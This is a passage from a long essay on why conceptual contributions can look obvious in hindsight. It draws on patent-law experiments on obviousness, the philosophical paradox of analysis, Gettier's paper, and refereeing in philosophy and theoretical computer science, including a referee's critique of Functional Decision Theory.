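Mandel, a law professor, concludes from such studies that people are cognitively incapable of judging from another person's perspective. That seems too strong, because the size of the error depends on the task. The title of *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules* indicates that the error is smaller when people take another's perspective than when they apply rules. People don't need to set aside their own knowledge completely to make useful estimates of what others would find hard.

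Memory errors may add to the problem. *Discovery Misattribution* presents data suggesting that people who have just solved a problem can mistake the experience for remembering. A reviewer who follows an argument closely and reaches its conclusion a line before the author states it might therefore feel that she had known it for years. This is conjecture about reviewers, but it would explain why someone might sincerely say "everybody knows this" about an idea she had never stated herself.

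### Baseballs and fishing lures

Under United States patent law, examiners must make guesses of this kind hundreds of thousands of times a year. To be patented, an invention must be new, useful, and more than an obvious step for someone with ordinary skill in the field at the time. The law excludes obvious advances because people will make them without the reward of a patent, and every patent restricts what everyone else can do. Step 3 of the four-step claim is therefore the law here, because an examiner who finds an invention obvious must refuse the patent. The remaining uncertainty is in step 2, whether the invention was as obvious as it now looks.

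*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reported the first experiment on this. Participants acted as mock jurors, and Mandel based the two scenarios on patents that had reached the courts. In one, an inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without one-to-one instruction. In the other, an inventor wanted to give a fishing lure a salty taste. Everyone read roughly a page on the existing products and the problem. One group then said whether a solution would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill. Another group answered the same question after reading one more sentence describing the invention, which was either a ball with the finger positions marked on it or a lure with salt in the plastic.

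Of the participants who had not seen the salted lure, 23% thought a solution was obvious, compared with 54% of those who had seen it. For the marked baseball, the figures were 34% and 71% after Mandel combined the original experiment with a later repeat.

These effects are about as large as those in other legal judgements, or a little larger, although Mandel describes them simply as larger. The studies he cites found that hindsight changed the decisions of 24% to 34% of mock jurors or judges. The gap of 37 points for the baseball is slightly above that range, and the gap of 31 points for the lure is within it.

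Mandel gave some participants instructions, modelled on real jury instructions, that described hindsight bias and told them to avoid it, but this did not significantly change their answers. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (271 Patent Blog, 2006), a patent lawyer's summary of the work, reports that participants who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than those who judged without knowing it. The summary also describes a technique that had worked in other commercial cases, in which the defence lawyer tells jurors that the other side wants them to be "Monday morning quarterbacks", but it failed when the question was obviousness. Slovic and Fischhoff had more success by making people explain how the opposite result could have come about, but this method is hard to apply to an invention such as the salted lure, which has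 no clear opposite.

### A hint that is easier to see afterwards

Mandel's next experiments tested a legal rule that courts had designed partly to control hindsight. Many inventions combine things that already existed, and the parts are easy to find once an examiner knows the combination. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears nearly all US patent appeals, therefore required some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led an ordinary practitioner to combine the parts. This could come from earlier documents, the nature of the problem or the general knowledge of the field. Critics said that this "suggestion test" protected trivial patents, because people rarely write down what everyone in their field already knows.

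*Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) found that mock jurors who received instructions on the suggestion test were no more likely to call an invention non-obvious than those who did not. So the test neither let trivial inventions through, as its critics feared, nor reduced hindsight bias, as its supporters hoped. Instructions based on the Supreme Court's own framework, from the 1966 case *Graham v. John Deere*, also made no significant difference.

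271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006) reports that when the earlier documents contained no suggestion to combine the parts, 42% of Mandel's participants thought a solution was obvious in foresight and 71% did in hindsight. When Mandel added an explicit suggestion, the figures were 49% and 85%. The suggestion therefore raised the share by 7 points among people who didn't know the invention and by 14 points among people who did. The difference may be chance, but it would be expected if readers easily overlook a suggestion until they know where it leads. Reviewers of conceptual papers often say that an idea was "already in" an earlier work. Even when the idea is there, they may overestimate how many of the work's readers had noticed it.

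Since instructions had failed, Mandel proposed that jurors hear about the problem and the earlier technology, decide whether a solution would have been obvious, and only then learn what the inventor had done. Lawyers call this bifurcation, and he recommended a similar split at the Patent Office. Bifurcation can't work when a judge decides the whole case alone. 271 Patent Blog explains that Mandel would have kept the suggestion test as second best for those cases, because it might still help with complex technology that his experiments had not covered.

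Bifurcation would remove the influence of the solution, because the jurors wouldn't have seen it, but it wouldn't necessarily make their decisions more accurate. The experiments show that people answer differently before and after seeing an invention, but they don't show which answer is right.

### The toothbrush experiment

Lunney and Johnson (2012) press this point against Mandel in *Not So Obvious after All*. They argue that bias means distance from the truth, and that he measured only the distance between two groups. They also think his participants knew too little, since a real jury hears days of evidence on false starts, the principles behind the earlier products and how the parts fit together. Someone with only a one-page summary may reasonably treat the solution itself as the best available clue to how hard the problem was.

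Lunney and Johnson point to what happened in court. A jury that knew all about the marked baseball still did not find it proven obvious. The trial judge overruled the jury, but an appeal court restored the jury's verdict by two votes to one. Judges also split two to two on whether the salted lure was obvious. Lunney and Johnson infer that both cases were close, and therefore that the hindsight figures are nearer the truth than the foresight figures. But they accept that the courts were applying a doctrine shaped by the fear of hindsight, which makes these decisions a poor standard for testing whether that fear is justified.

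They also object that Mandel asked the foresight group whether *a* solution was obvious but asked the hindsight group whether *this* one was. The different wording could have affected the answers, but the objection is weaker than it looks. If this solution is obvious, then some solution is, so the foresight group should logically have said yes at least as often as the hindsight group. They said yes much less often, most likely because they couldn't think of a solution.

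Lunney and Johnson then ran their own version of Mandel's experiment, in which the problem was to design a cheap toothbrush that would clean between teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Of the students who did not see a solution, 48% thought one would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who saw the patented brush. This reproduces Mandel's effect with a different invention and sceptical experimenters, though the gap is smaller, at 22 points.

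Two more groups of fifty learned that somebody had solved the problem and read four possible designs, without being told which one was real. In one of these groups, 38% called the patented design obvious, not significantly different from the 48% in the foresight group. So hearing that a solution existed, and seeing it among three decoys, did not make it look more obvious.

The other group first wrote down how they would solve the problem themselves. People often suggest a similar remedy for reviewers, which is to commit to an answer before seeing the author's. In this group, 58% called the patented design obvious, compared with 38% in the group that had not written anything (p = 0.07), so the exercise didn't make the design look harder. Lunney and Johnson suggest that it made the students think more like skilled practitioners, and that seeing the answer has a similar effect. On this view,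 lay people overestimate how hard technical problems are, and hindsight corrects them.

The data don't support that conclusion very well. The 58% isn't significantly different from the 70% in full hindsight, but it lies almost exactly between 70% and the foresight figure of 48%, so it can't show which of them is right. A few minutes of writing also seems unlikely to give a student the expertise of a dental engineer. The exercise changed the ratings of the decoys erratically. The last design on the list was called obvious by 6% of people without the exercise and 48% with it, which suggests that people were using the list differently.

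The most interesting result, given in a footnote, is that thirteen of the fifty students who had to write a solution either said they couldn't think of one or left the space blank, yet all thirteen later called at least one of the four designs obvious. Seven of them chose the patented one. They had been asked about a person of ordinary skill rather than themselves, some may not have tried, and thirteen is a very small sample. Still, this is a nearly pure case of hindsight obviousness. A count of how many of the other 37 came up with the patented brush would be a better measure of its real obviousness than any of the percentages.

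### How courts reconstruct foresight

Judges noticed the problem long before psychologists did. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007), a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes the Supreme Court's 1882 remark that after an invention succeeds, "it may seem very plain to any one" that he could have done it too. Courts look for a suggestion of the invention in earlier work, but they also consider indirect evidence of what people at the time could do: whether people in the field had long felt a need for the invention, whether others had tried and failed to make it, and whether it sold well.

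Lunney and Johnson discuss a strong example of this evidence, a sewing-machine case from 1897. The court admitted that the patented improvement now looked very simple. But one manufacturer had for years employed a vast number of skilled workmen on machines that already contained a brace they could easily have adapted, and none of them had thought of the improvement. The same company later used it in more than nine million machines. A record like this can distinguish a hard idea from an easy one, which examining the idea alone cannot do.

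Most records are less clear. A product may sell because of its advertising, and others may have failed to invent it because they were working on something else. Mandel found in 2006 that giving mock jurors evidence of this kind did not cure their hindsight bias. The order in which people consider the evidence may matter, though. According to 717 Madison Place's *Article Suggestion*, a 2012 Federal Circuit opinion drew on hindsight research, including Mandel's, when it required courts to weigh such evidence before deciding that an invention is obvious, rather than using it afterwards to test that conclusion.

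Hindsight can also enter through the description of the problem. In *Graham v. John Deere*, the inventor had rearranged the parts of a plough so that it survived hitting rocks. Nobody fully understood at the time why the arrangement worked. His lawyer later suggested that it let the shank, the plough's curved shaft, flex along its whole length. Although its opinion warns against hindsight, the Supreme Court held the arrangement obvious, reasoning that anyone who knew this flexing was useful would "immediately see" what to do. Lunney and Johnson point out that the usefulness of the flexing was the insight, and that the Court had included it in the description of the problem.

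### KSR v. Teleflex and its effects

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). Teleflex held the rights to a patent on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor attached to its support. Adjustable pedals and sensors already existed. A trial court held the combination obvious, but the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the trial court had made no specific finding of a reason to attach a sensor to the support of an earlier adjustable pedal. The earlier patents had addressed different problems.

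The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. It kept the suggestion test as a useful guide but rejected it as a rigid requirement. Any need known in the field could now supply a reason to combine existing parts, not only the problem the inventor had in mind. The Court credited the ordinary practitioner with "ordinary creativity", and said a combination could be obvious because it was obvious to try, if the market wanted a solution and there were only a few predictable options. It acknowledged the risk of hindsight but did not want concern about that risk to prevent the use of common sense. Mandel, in *Another Missed Opportunity*, complains that the Court didn't take the risk seriously.

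*Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) found that courts did reach findings of obviousness substantially more often after the decision, with a bigger shift in trial courts than in the Federal Circuit. Mandel's 2016 study found that both had later drifted back towards their earlier pattern. The swings are much larger over a longer period. By Lunney and Johnson's figures, obviousness explained about 65% of the infringement cases that patent holders lost on appeal between the 1940s and 1982, under 5% of their losses in 2005, and nearly 20% after *KSR*. The mix of cases changed over those years, but judges' psychology can't have changed that much, so how often an obvious-looking invention gets rejected evidently depends a great deal on the rules as well as on psychology.

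Judgements of obviousness also depend on who makes them. In the 2016 study, Mandel compared decisions across the Patent Office and the courts, and found that decision-makers in similar positions disagreed strikingly often about the same case. Those with technical training seemed no better than others at judging what an ordinary practitioner would find obvious, though they may have shown slightly less hindsight bias.

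This much disagreement would do harm even if nobody were biased. Mandel's *The Non-Obvious Problem* models a patent system whose decisions are right on average but inconsistent. Trivial inventions then sometimes get patents and important ones sometimes don't, so people submit too many trivial inventions and too few important ones. If reviewers are equally inconsistent about obviousness, many researchers will have good conceptual papers rejected and reason to complain, even if reviewers don't generally undervalue such papers.

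### From inventions to definitions

Applying these results to peer review is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments on anagrams, tunes, baseballs, lures and toothbrushes involved a peer reviewer or a conceptual paper. It isn't clear that anyone has run an experiment on reviewers of conceptual papers.

One reason for caution is that mock jurors aren't specialists. 271 Patent Blog puts the advantage of patent examiners over judges and juries at 0.2 standard deviations. That number is probably an estimate carried over from other tasks, because Mandel's participants were mock jurors and *Leading Cases* supports the same advantage with the 1991 meta-analysis that Hertwig and colleagues cite. Expertise also weakens the best defence of hindsight, which is Lunney and Johnson's argument that seeing the answer makes up for a juror's lack of skill. A reviewer who already has the skill doesn't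 need that correction, so if seeing the answer pushes her towards "obvious", the push is more likely to be an error.

The closest evidence on working specialists is *The Road Not Taken*, a study of real patent applications. It argues that inventors who enter an unfamiliar area of technology face many possible paths and have little to guide them, but an examiner who knows which path worked finds it hard to see why anyone would have preferred another. Examiners should therefore overrate obviousness most when the technology was new to the inventor. The evidence includes cases in which examiners withdrew an obviousness rejection after the applicant objected. A withdrawal doesn't prove the rejection was wrong, since applicants can also win by persistence. If the argument is right, it should apply strongly to alignment, a young field where researchers have few settled results to guide them.

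The other reason for caution is that a definition differs from an invention. Mandel distinguishes inventions that are hard to conceive of but easy to make, such as Post-it notes, from those that anyone can conceive of but few can make, such as an HIV vaccine. A clarification is closer to the Post-it note. But an invention has to work, and the inventor of a lure can test it in the water. A reviewer who calls a definition obvious may also doubt that it is correct or that anybody needs it, and the question posed in the patent experiments excluded those doubts.

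Reviewers also have less reason than patent examiners to reject work only because it is obvious, and no law requires them to. A patent on an obvious invention lets one company charge everyone else for something they would soon have had anyway, while an obvious but useful paper takes up a place at a conference and some of its readers' time.

Mandel would define obviousness as the probability that an ordinary practitioner, working on the problem, would have found the invention. This works well for the lure, because a fisherman can want a salty lure without having any idea how to make one. It is much harder to apply to a clarification, because the measured difficulty would depend largely on how the experimenter worded the problem. Asking how a system could learn the wrong goal from the right reward would reveal most of the inner–outer distinction, as the Supreme Court's wording of the problem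 did with the plough. If the experimenter asked only what could go wrong with advanced AI, hardly anyone would come up with the distinction, but the same would be true of any other particular idea.

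## Why a correct analysis can look empty, and how philosophers referee one

When a salted fishing lure looks obvious, it is because of what the people judging it already know. A correct definition can also look obvious because a reader seems to learn from it only that a thing is itself. This would affect even a reader with a perfect memory and no bias.

### The paradox of analysis

Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. C. H. Langford put it in 1942 to G. E. Moore, one of the founders of analytic philosophy, who had spent much of his career analysing concepts. Moore's stock example was "to be a brother is to be a male sibling". The argument goes as follows:

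1. The analysis is correct only if "brother" and "male sibling" mean the same.
2. If two expressions mean the same, swapping one for the other leaves the meaning of a sentence unchanged.
3. So "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" means the same as "to be a brother is to be a brother".
4. "To be a brother is to be a brother" informs nobody.
5. So the analysis, if it is correct, informs nobody.

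If the two expressions differ in meaning, the argument stops at premise 1, but then the analysis is wrong. So every analysis would be either wrong or empty. That can't be right, because a child can know that brothers are brothers and still have to learn that they are male siblings. Philosophers disagree about which premise to reject.

Moore admitted that he couldn't solve the puzzle, as O'Connor (2009) recounts in *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis*. He suggested that both statements are in some sense about the words as well as about brothers, but he couldn't say in what sense. If he was right, part of what people learn from an analysis is how two expressions are related, and a reader who calls it "just a matter of words" is partly right. Of the usual replies to the puzzle, this one most supports a reviewer who suspects relabelling.

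Another reply uses a distinction that Gottlob Frege had drawn fifty years earlier, between the thing an expression picks out and the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both pick out Venus, but somebody had to discover this. Similarly, "male sibling" shows two components that "brother" doesn't, so the two expressions can pick out the same people without being interchangeable in every respect. Either premise 1 or premise 2 then fails, depending on what "mean the same" covers. On this view, one reader can learn something from a definition that is empty for another reader who had already connected the two descriptions. A definition may therefore be trivial to a reviewer and still inform most of the paper's audience.

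A third reply is that people can use a concept without being able to state the rule they are following, much as they speak grammatically without knowing any grammar. Most adults can recognise a lie, but many, if asked to define one, would forget to say whether it has to be false or whether the liar has to intend to deceive. When they read a good definition, they check it against their own use of the word and find that it fits. A correct analysis should therefore make the reader think "I knew that", and this reaction is some evidence that the analysis is correct, but very weak evidence that the reader could have written the definition herself.

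This reply supports the first step of the four-step claim, at least for definitions of familiar concepts, and it explains the feeling without assuming any failure of memory. But "a brother is a brother" also gets the reaction "I knew that", so a reviewer needs some other test to tell a good definition from an empty one.

### Carnap's explication

Rudolf Carnap offered such a test by dropping the requirement in premise 1 that the two expressions mean the same. His procedure, explication, replaces a vague concept with a new one that has to meet four criteria: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

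Carnap's example was "fish", a word people once used for more or less anything that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that leaves whales out. They could have chosen a concept closer to the old one, but many more generalizations are true of the animals in the narrower group. Carnap counted that as fruitfulness, since he called a concept fruitful if people can use it to state many laws or prove many theorems.

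The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept on the old subject, while the other three criteria ensure that the replacement is worth making. Fruitfulness is a matter of degree. Simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on everything else. The criteria can conflict, as in the whale example, where similarity gives way to fruitfulness. Carnap also accepted that some psychological concepts may have no good numerical version, so that forcing precision on them would make them less useful.

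By these criteria, relabelling an old concept scores perfectly on similarity but improves nothing else. So a reviewer who finds a definition obvious can set that impression aside and ask what people can now state, prove or decide that they couldn't with the old concept. But fruitfulness mostly shows up later, in other people's work, and the reviewer has to decide within months.

### Gettier's three pages

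*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) is a very short piece of conceptual work that got credit at once. In the early 1960s, many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if it is true, you believe it and you have good reason to. Gettier described two cases that meet all three conditions but aren't knowledge. In the first, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge.

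Gettier's paper runs to about 930 words, and Turri, in *In Gettier's wake*, thinks it has more citations per word than any other work of philosophy. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that philosophical theories are hardly ever refuted conclusively, but that Gödel and Gettier may have done it. According to UMass Amherst's *In Memoriam*, nobody was more surprised by the response than Gettier. Dealy, in *Remembrance*, recalls asking him whether he had really pulled the paper out of a desk drawer when he was under pressure to publish. Gettier said it was a filing cabinet, and added, "That's all we ever did at Wayne: try to come up with counterexamples." The paper seems to have looked routine to him because he and his colleagues at Wayne State University looked for counterexamples every day. If he undervalued it, hindsight obviousness was probably not the reason, since he had produced it himself.

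Sleigh writes in *Remembrance* that Gettier sent the journal *Analysis* the standard definition of knowledge, the counterexamples and little else, and that the journal accepted the paper on the condition that he add to it, which he did reluctantly. Somebody at the journal evidently thought the submission was too slight.

The value of Gettier's paper was easy to see, partly because he quoted definitions of knowledge by two living philosophers, Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, with page references. The quotations served as a foresight judgement, recorded before his paper appeared. A reader who felt that justified true belief obviously wasn't knowledge could see on the first page that two leading experts had defined knowledge in almost exactly that way within the previous seven years. Readers could also check the cases in a few minutes, without special training.

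Philosophers had also agreed on what a counterexample would prove. Weatherson observes that they took Gettier cases as immediately fatal to the definition of knowledge, but they rarely treat counterexamples to utilitarianism that way, even though it very often recommends actions that seem wrong. If Gettier's readers had treated the definition the same way as utilitarianism, they could have admitted that the ten-coins case was awkward and kept the definition.

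These conditions were recent. In *Justified True Belief*, Verhaegh (2025) examined nine epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge, and that many philosophers thought of knowledge and belief as quite different mental acts. Ayer proposed something close to the later definition in 1947, and by 1952 Gilbert Ryle described such definitions as "quite a vogue". Norman Malcolm, who had a dominant influence on Gettier at Cornell, introduced the use of imagined cases to test them. So Gettier wrote for readers who already cared about the definition and accepted his method.

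Cases similar to Gettier's had appeared before 1963 and had much less effect. Dharmottara, an Indian philosopher of the eighth century, described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water and happens to find real water in the same spot. In 1948 Bertrand Russell described a man who reads the right time off a stopped clock. A reviewer in 1963 could therefore have said, with some justification, that the idea was already within reach. But the earlier authors had no popular definition of knowledge to refute with their examples.

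This is a single famous example, chosen because it succeeded, and it is a refutation. Someone who introduces a distinction that nobody had denied has no opponent like Ayer to quote. But some clarifications could use the same method. If an author can cite a published passage in which a competent person conflates the two things, the reviewer has evidence that the distinction was not obvious to everybody.

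### What philosophy journals ask for

Gettier could not submit those three pages to the Australasian Journal of Philosophy today. The journal's *Editorial Policy and Procedures* requires articles to have at least 4,500 words, nearly five times as many as he used. The journal also takes shorter discussion notes, but they must respond to something it recently published. *Analysis* still publishes short work. Its incoming editors set a maximum of 4,000 words and preferred shorter papers, other things being equal, in the announcement reprinted in Daily Nous' *Analysis (the Philosophy Journal) to Broaden Scope* (2016). Ergo's *Submission Guidelines* set no limit, but longer papers are supposed to have "correspondingly more news value".

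Philosophy journals' criteria for referees are fairly favourable to work that clarifies. In its *Instructions to Referees*, the Australasian Journal of Philosophy mainly asks whether the submission achieves its aim and whether it is important for the journal to publish an article with that aim. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, in its *Instructions for Referees*, asks about interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarship. Neither journal lists difficulty, which the Open Philanthropy Project asked its reviewers of MIRI's papers to assess. The editors of the Journal of the American Philosophical Association promise to favour "papers that start trends rather than merely adding epicycles to going trends".

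Hindsight could still harm a paper by making it seem unoriginal. The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most prestigious in the field, seeks "sustained, original contributions" and does not publish primarily expository papers. If a referee comes to feel that she already knew a distinction, she will naturally see a paper about it as exposition.

Philosophers' complaints about their referees are mostly about something other than obviousness, though. Richard Yetter Chappell, whose advice appears in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), thinks referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, judgement of whether the argument succeeds. He would have them begin with what is interesting and original in a paper, including how much light it sheds on "previously-shadowy areas of logical space". He worries that referees reject papers merely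 because they can think of objections. A referee looking for objections may reject any bold paper, even one she doesn't find obvious.

Comments under another post, Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), suggest something similar. One reader finds it hard to imagine a journal today accepting W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", a famous attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, because much of it is sloppy and many readers are unsure what the steps of its argument are. The same reader values the paper because Quine "sees differently". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replies that he would like to think he would have told Quine to shorten the first four sections and keep the eye-opening fifth, but that people find arguments easier to engage with. These comments speculate about a paper that did get published, but they suggest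 how referees could fail to credit a new way of seeing a problem because they focus on the arguments around it.

*Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy* offers another explanation for unfair rejections. It argues, partly from the history of the journal *Mind*, that journals favor particular philosophical approaches. If so, outsiders with an unfamiliar style would do badly whatever they submitted.

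Leading philosophy journals reject most of the papers they receive. PJIP (2024), which runs a directory of philosophy journals, collected acceptance rates from 50 of them, mostly for 2023. The average was 21.1%, but *Ethics* accepted 1.5% and the *Philosophical Review* 2.2%. The *Journal of Philosophy* received 238 submissions between March and May 2024 and accepted 4. In the first half of 2025 it received 403 and had accepted one of them by July. Daily Nous later pointed out that this figure overstates how selective the journal was, because 108 of the 403 were still in progress and the count leaves out earlier submissions accepted in the same months. The journal publishes about thirty papers a year. In January 2026 it suspended new submissions to work through a backlog of papers it had already accepted.

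These rates don't show that philosophers undervalue clarification. Most of what philosophers submit is conceptual work of some kind, so there is no large group of empirical papers that journals accept more readily. A journal that receives several hundred papers and has room for thirty has to reject most of them, including many good ones. The figures do show that authors often get no explanation. Editors had rejected 192 of the 403 papers without sending them to a referee, after 17 days on average, and across the 22 journals for which PJIP had data, an average of 45% of papers came back with comments. If an editor rejects a paper at this stage because "everybody knows this", the author may never learn the reason.

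### Functional decision theory as an explication

A referee has published the reasons for his judgment of one alignment paper, "Functional Decision Theory" by Yudkowsky and Soares. The paper belongs to agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that seeks mathematical and philosophical accounts of reasoning, agency and decision. It proposes a new definition of rational choice. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New paper*, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would yield the best outcome.

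The usual rival to functional decision theory is causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the option it expects to cause the best outcome. The two theories give different answers in a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the right box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Suppose you can see the million. Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in them and taking both gets you $1,000 more. Under functional decision theory, you should take only the right box, because if the function's output were to take both, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left that box empty.

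Carnap's criteria give a way to assess an analysis that looks empty. Most of the material here comes from *On Functional Decision Theory* by Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory and refereed the paper "Functional Decision Theory".

On similarity, he thinks the new concept departs too far from ordinary use. If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, he writes, of course you should pay. Under functional decision theory you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Carnap would add that zoologists were right to stop counting whales as fish, so a departure from ordinary use can be justified if it brings enough benefit.

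The definition is weakest on exactness. To use it, an agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and then work out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to do this, and they flag it as the main open question. Schwarz points out that when mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept everything they can derive from it, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned that way, it would conclude that taking both boxes would leave the right-hand box both empty and full.

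The two sides differ most on fruitfulness. The definition gives a single rule for several old puzzles, and in many of them agents who follow it end up richer on average. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success, since somebody already facing blackmail does much better by paying. He adds that a causal decision theorist with enough pride would also refuse to pay, and one who cared about others would also cooperate with a copy of herself, so much of the benefit is available without a new theory. The rule is simple enough to fit in a sentence, but its simplicity should count for little until somebody has filled in the missing part.

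The definition is not a relabelling of causal decision theory, because the two recommend different actions, but it could still be a relabelling of something else. Schwarz notes that it closely resembles Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, neither of which the paper mentioned. One of Schwarz's counterexamples suggests a difference. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends having them. A theory based only on the man's own dispositions would seem to give no reason to consider his father's choice. So functional decision theory may be new in this respect, although Schwarz regards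 the difference as a flaw. A reviewer has to compare a definition with its closest relatives to settle whether it is a relabelling, and if the paper doesn't name them, she has to find them herself.

### The referee's report

Schwarz recommended that the journal let the authors resubmit after major revisions. The editors instead rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision, and he calls their decision understandable. He stresses that failing to convince him was not a reason to reject it, since published papers rarely do. He gives four standards for publication: a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, position itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thinks this paper met only the first.

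He lists six complaints, leaving out smaller ones:

- The paper wavers between two versions of the theory. In much of it, the agent seems to ask what would happen if she took one box, which would make the theory a special case of causal decision theory. Elsewhere she asks what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box.
- It doesn't explain how to reason from an impossible supposition.
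- It claims that a theorem supporting causal decision theory, which derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, carries over easily. Schwarz thinks that the new theory contradicts the theorem's first assumptions.
- It repeatedly claims that the theory "outperforms" its rivals, without a neutral measure of performance.
- It omits Fisher and Gauthier.
- Its criticisms of rival theories are "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken".

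None of these is a complaint that the central idea was obvious. Schwarz thought it made a significant point and led to "insane" advice, and people rarely call the same idea both insane and obvious. The word "unoriginal" comes closest, but he applied it to the attacks on other theories. His complaint about the omission of Fisher and Gauthier does concern originality, and earlier work can look closer to a new idea once one knows the idea. But he named two works that anybody can check, and he asked the authors to explain how their theory related to them, not to withdraw the claim to novelty.

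Schwarz mainly attributes the rejection to the presentation, which he says was much less clear and accurate than it could have been. He also denies that the authors' status as outsiders had anything to do with it, but he is describing his own motives, and a referee may not know all of them. His account also leaves open what any other referee wrote and how the editors weighed it.

Supporters of functional decision theory dispute the substance of Schwarz's criticism. *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* describes several of his claims as unfair or plain wrong. Another supporter, quoted in the comments under his post, argues that he made a mistake when he asked how it could be relevant that people who refuse to pay are less likely to be blackmailed. The theory's defenders consider that relevance the whole insight. Referees will sometimes not accept a purported clarification,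 and it will then look confused to them rather than obvious, because hindsight obviousness can only affect a reader who has come to agree.

It is hard to say how typical his reaction was. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that academic decision theorists don't take the theory seriously but have discussed it very little in public.

### The related paper that a journal accepted

MIRI announced in its November 2019 newsletter that The Journal of Philosophy had accepted "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and the academic philosopher Ben Levinstein. The paper also defends functional decision theory. Its title refers to an old puzzle in which Death has predicted which city you will flee to and will be waiting there. Whichever city you choose, causal decision theory gives you a reason to prefer the other.

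One of the most selective journals in philosophy accepted a paper built on the idea that another journal had rejected in a different form. This counts against the view that philosophical referees can't give the idea credit, but it doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. The familiarity of the problem can't explain it either, because both papers started from puzzles that decision theorists already knew. A co-author trained in the field may have helped with the faults Schwarz found, especially the handling of earlier literature. The papers also had different referees, which can matter a good deal when acceptance rates are this low.

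## How mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists judge simple ideas

In theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how fast, new definitions compete with hard proofs for the same conference places, so a preference for one over the other can affect what gets accepted. Acceptance rates at philosophy journals can't reveal such a preference, because philosophers submit mostly conceptual work. The field's most prestigious conferences are the annual Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) and Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS). In March 2008, ten theorists complained in the *Statement on Conceptual Contributions in Theory* that programme committees were favouring hard proofs.

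### What the ten theorists claimed

The signers included Richard Karp, Shafi Goldwasser, Oded Goldreich and Scott Aaronson, who posted the statement on his blog. Goldreich keeps a copy on his site as *On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues, 2008). The signers objected to two attitudes they thought were spreading among committees. One was to give the dominant weight to technical considerations and little to conceptual ones. The other was to see technical simplicity as a drawback, without realizing that a simple observation can change how people think and open the way to significant progress. The complaints overlap but are distinct, because a conceptual contribution such as a new model of computation can require long proofs, and a short proof can settle an old question without changing anybody's view of it.

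The signers used "conceptual" to mean the parts of a paper that an author can communicate briefly, with little notation, but that change the reader's understanding. These are the parts researchers are most likely to discuss in the hallway. They can be the paper's main message, such as a new problem that interests the wider field, or something along the way, such as a connection between two known problems. Most papers are both conceptual and technical under this definition, which is broader than conceptual clarification because it covers any result that changes how outsiders see the world.

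The signers' explanation is close to the first three steps of the four-step claim. Experts who understand a conceptual contribution tend to find it obvious, because they have absorbed it completely into their view of the subject. The signers considered this good in itself, but a problem when the same experts evaluate the paper, because they "forget that these contributions were not obvious at all before being made". When somebody dismisses a paper as obvious, the signers wanted colleagues to ask, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" But to answer, the expert has to remember how the contribution seemed before reading the paper, and the signers had just described that memory as unreliable.

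Aaronson gave a slightly different explanation when a commenter challenged him. He wrote that people often say a paper's answer is obvious once you have asked the question or defined the model that way. In his view, they recognize that nobody had asked the question before, but don't appreciate it enough. A reviewer who reacts like this may be right that the answer is obvious once the question is asked, and may remember that she had never thought of the question. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to give too little credit for asking it. So reviewers could undervalue conceptual work in the way Aaronson describes without any hindsight bias.

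### Objections from other theorists

The post drew 102 comments. Most of the early ones were supportive, but several well-known researchers disagreed. The mathematician Gil Kalai thought referees already knew the points in the statement. They know that conceptual contributions matter, though not every paper that claims to make one does, and that ideas that look obvious afterwards were sometimes, but not always, obvious beforehand. He thought referees and committees had to find the right balance for each paper, and that a general rule didn't help them. He approved of the high bar for papers claiming a conceptual breakthrough. He also found the petition strange because its signers already had plenty of influence. One signer, Bernard Chazelle, was on the STOC 2008 committee whose efforts the statement praised.

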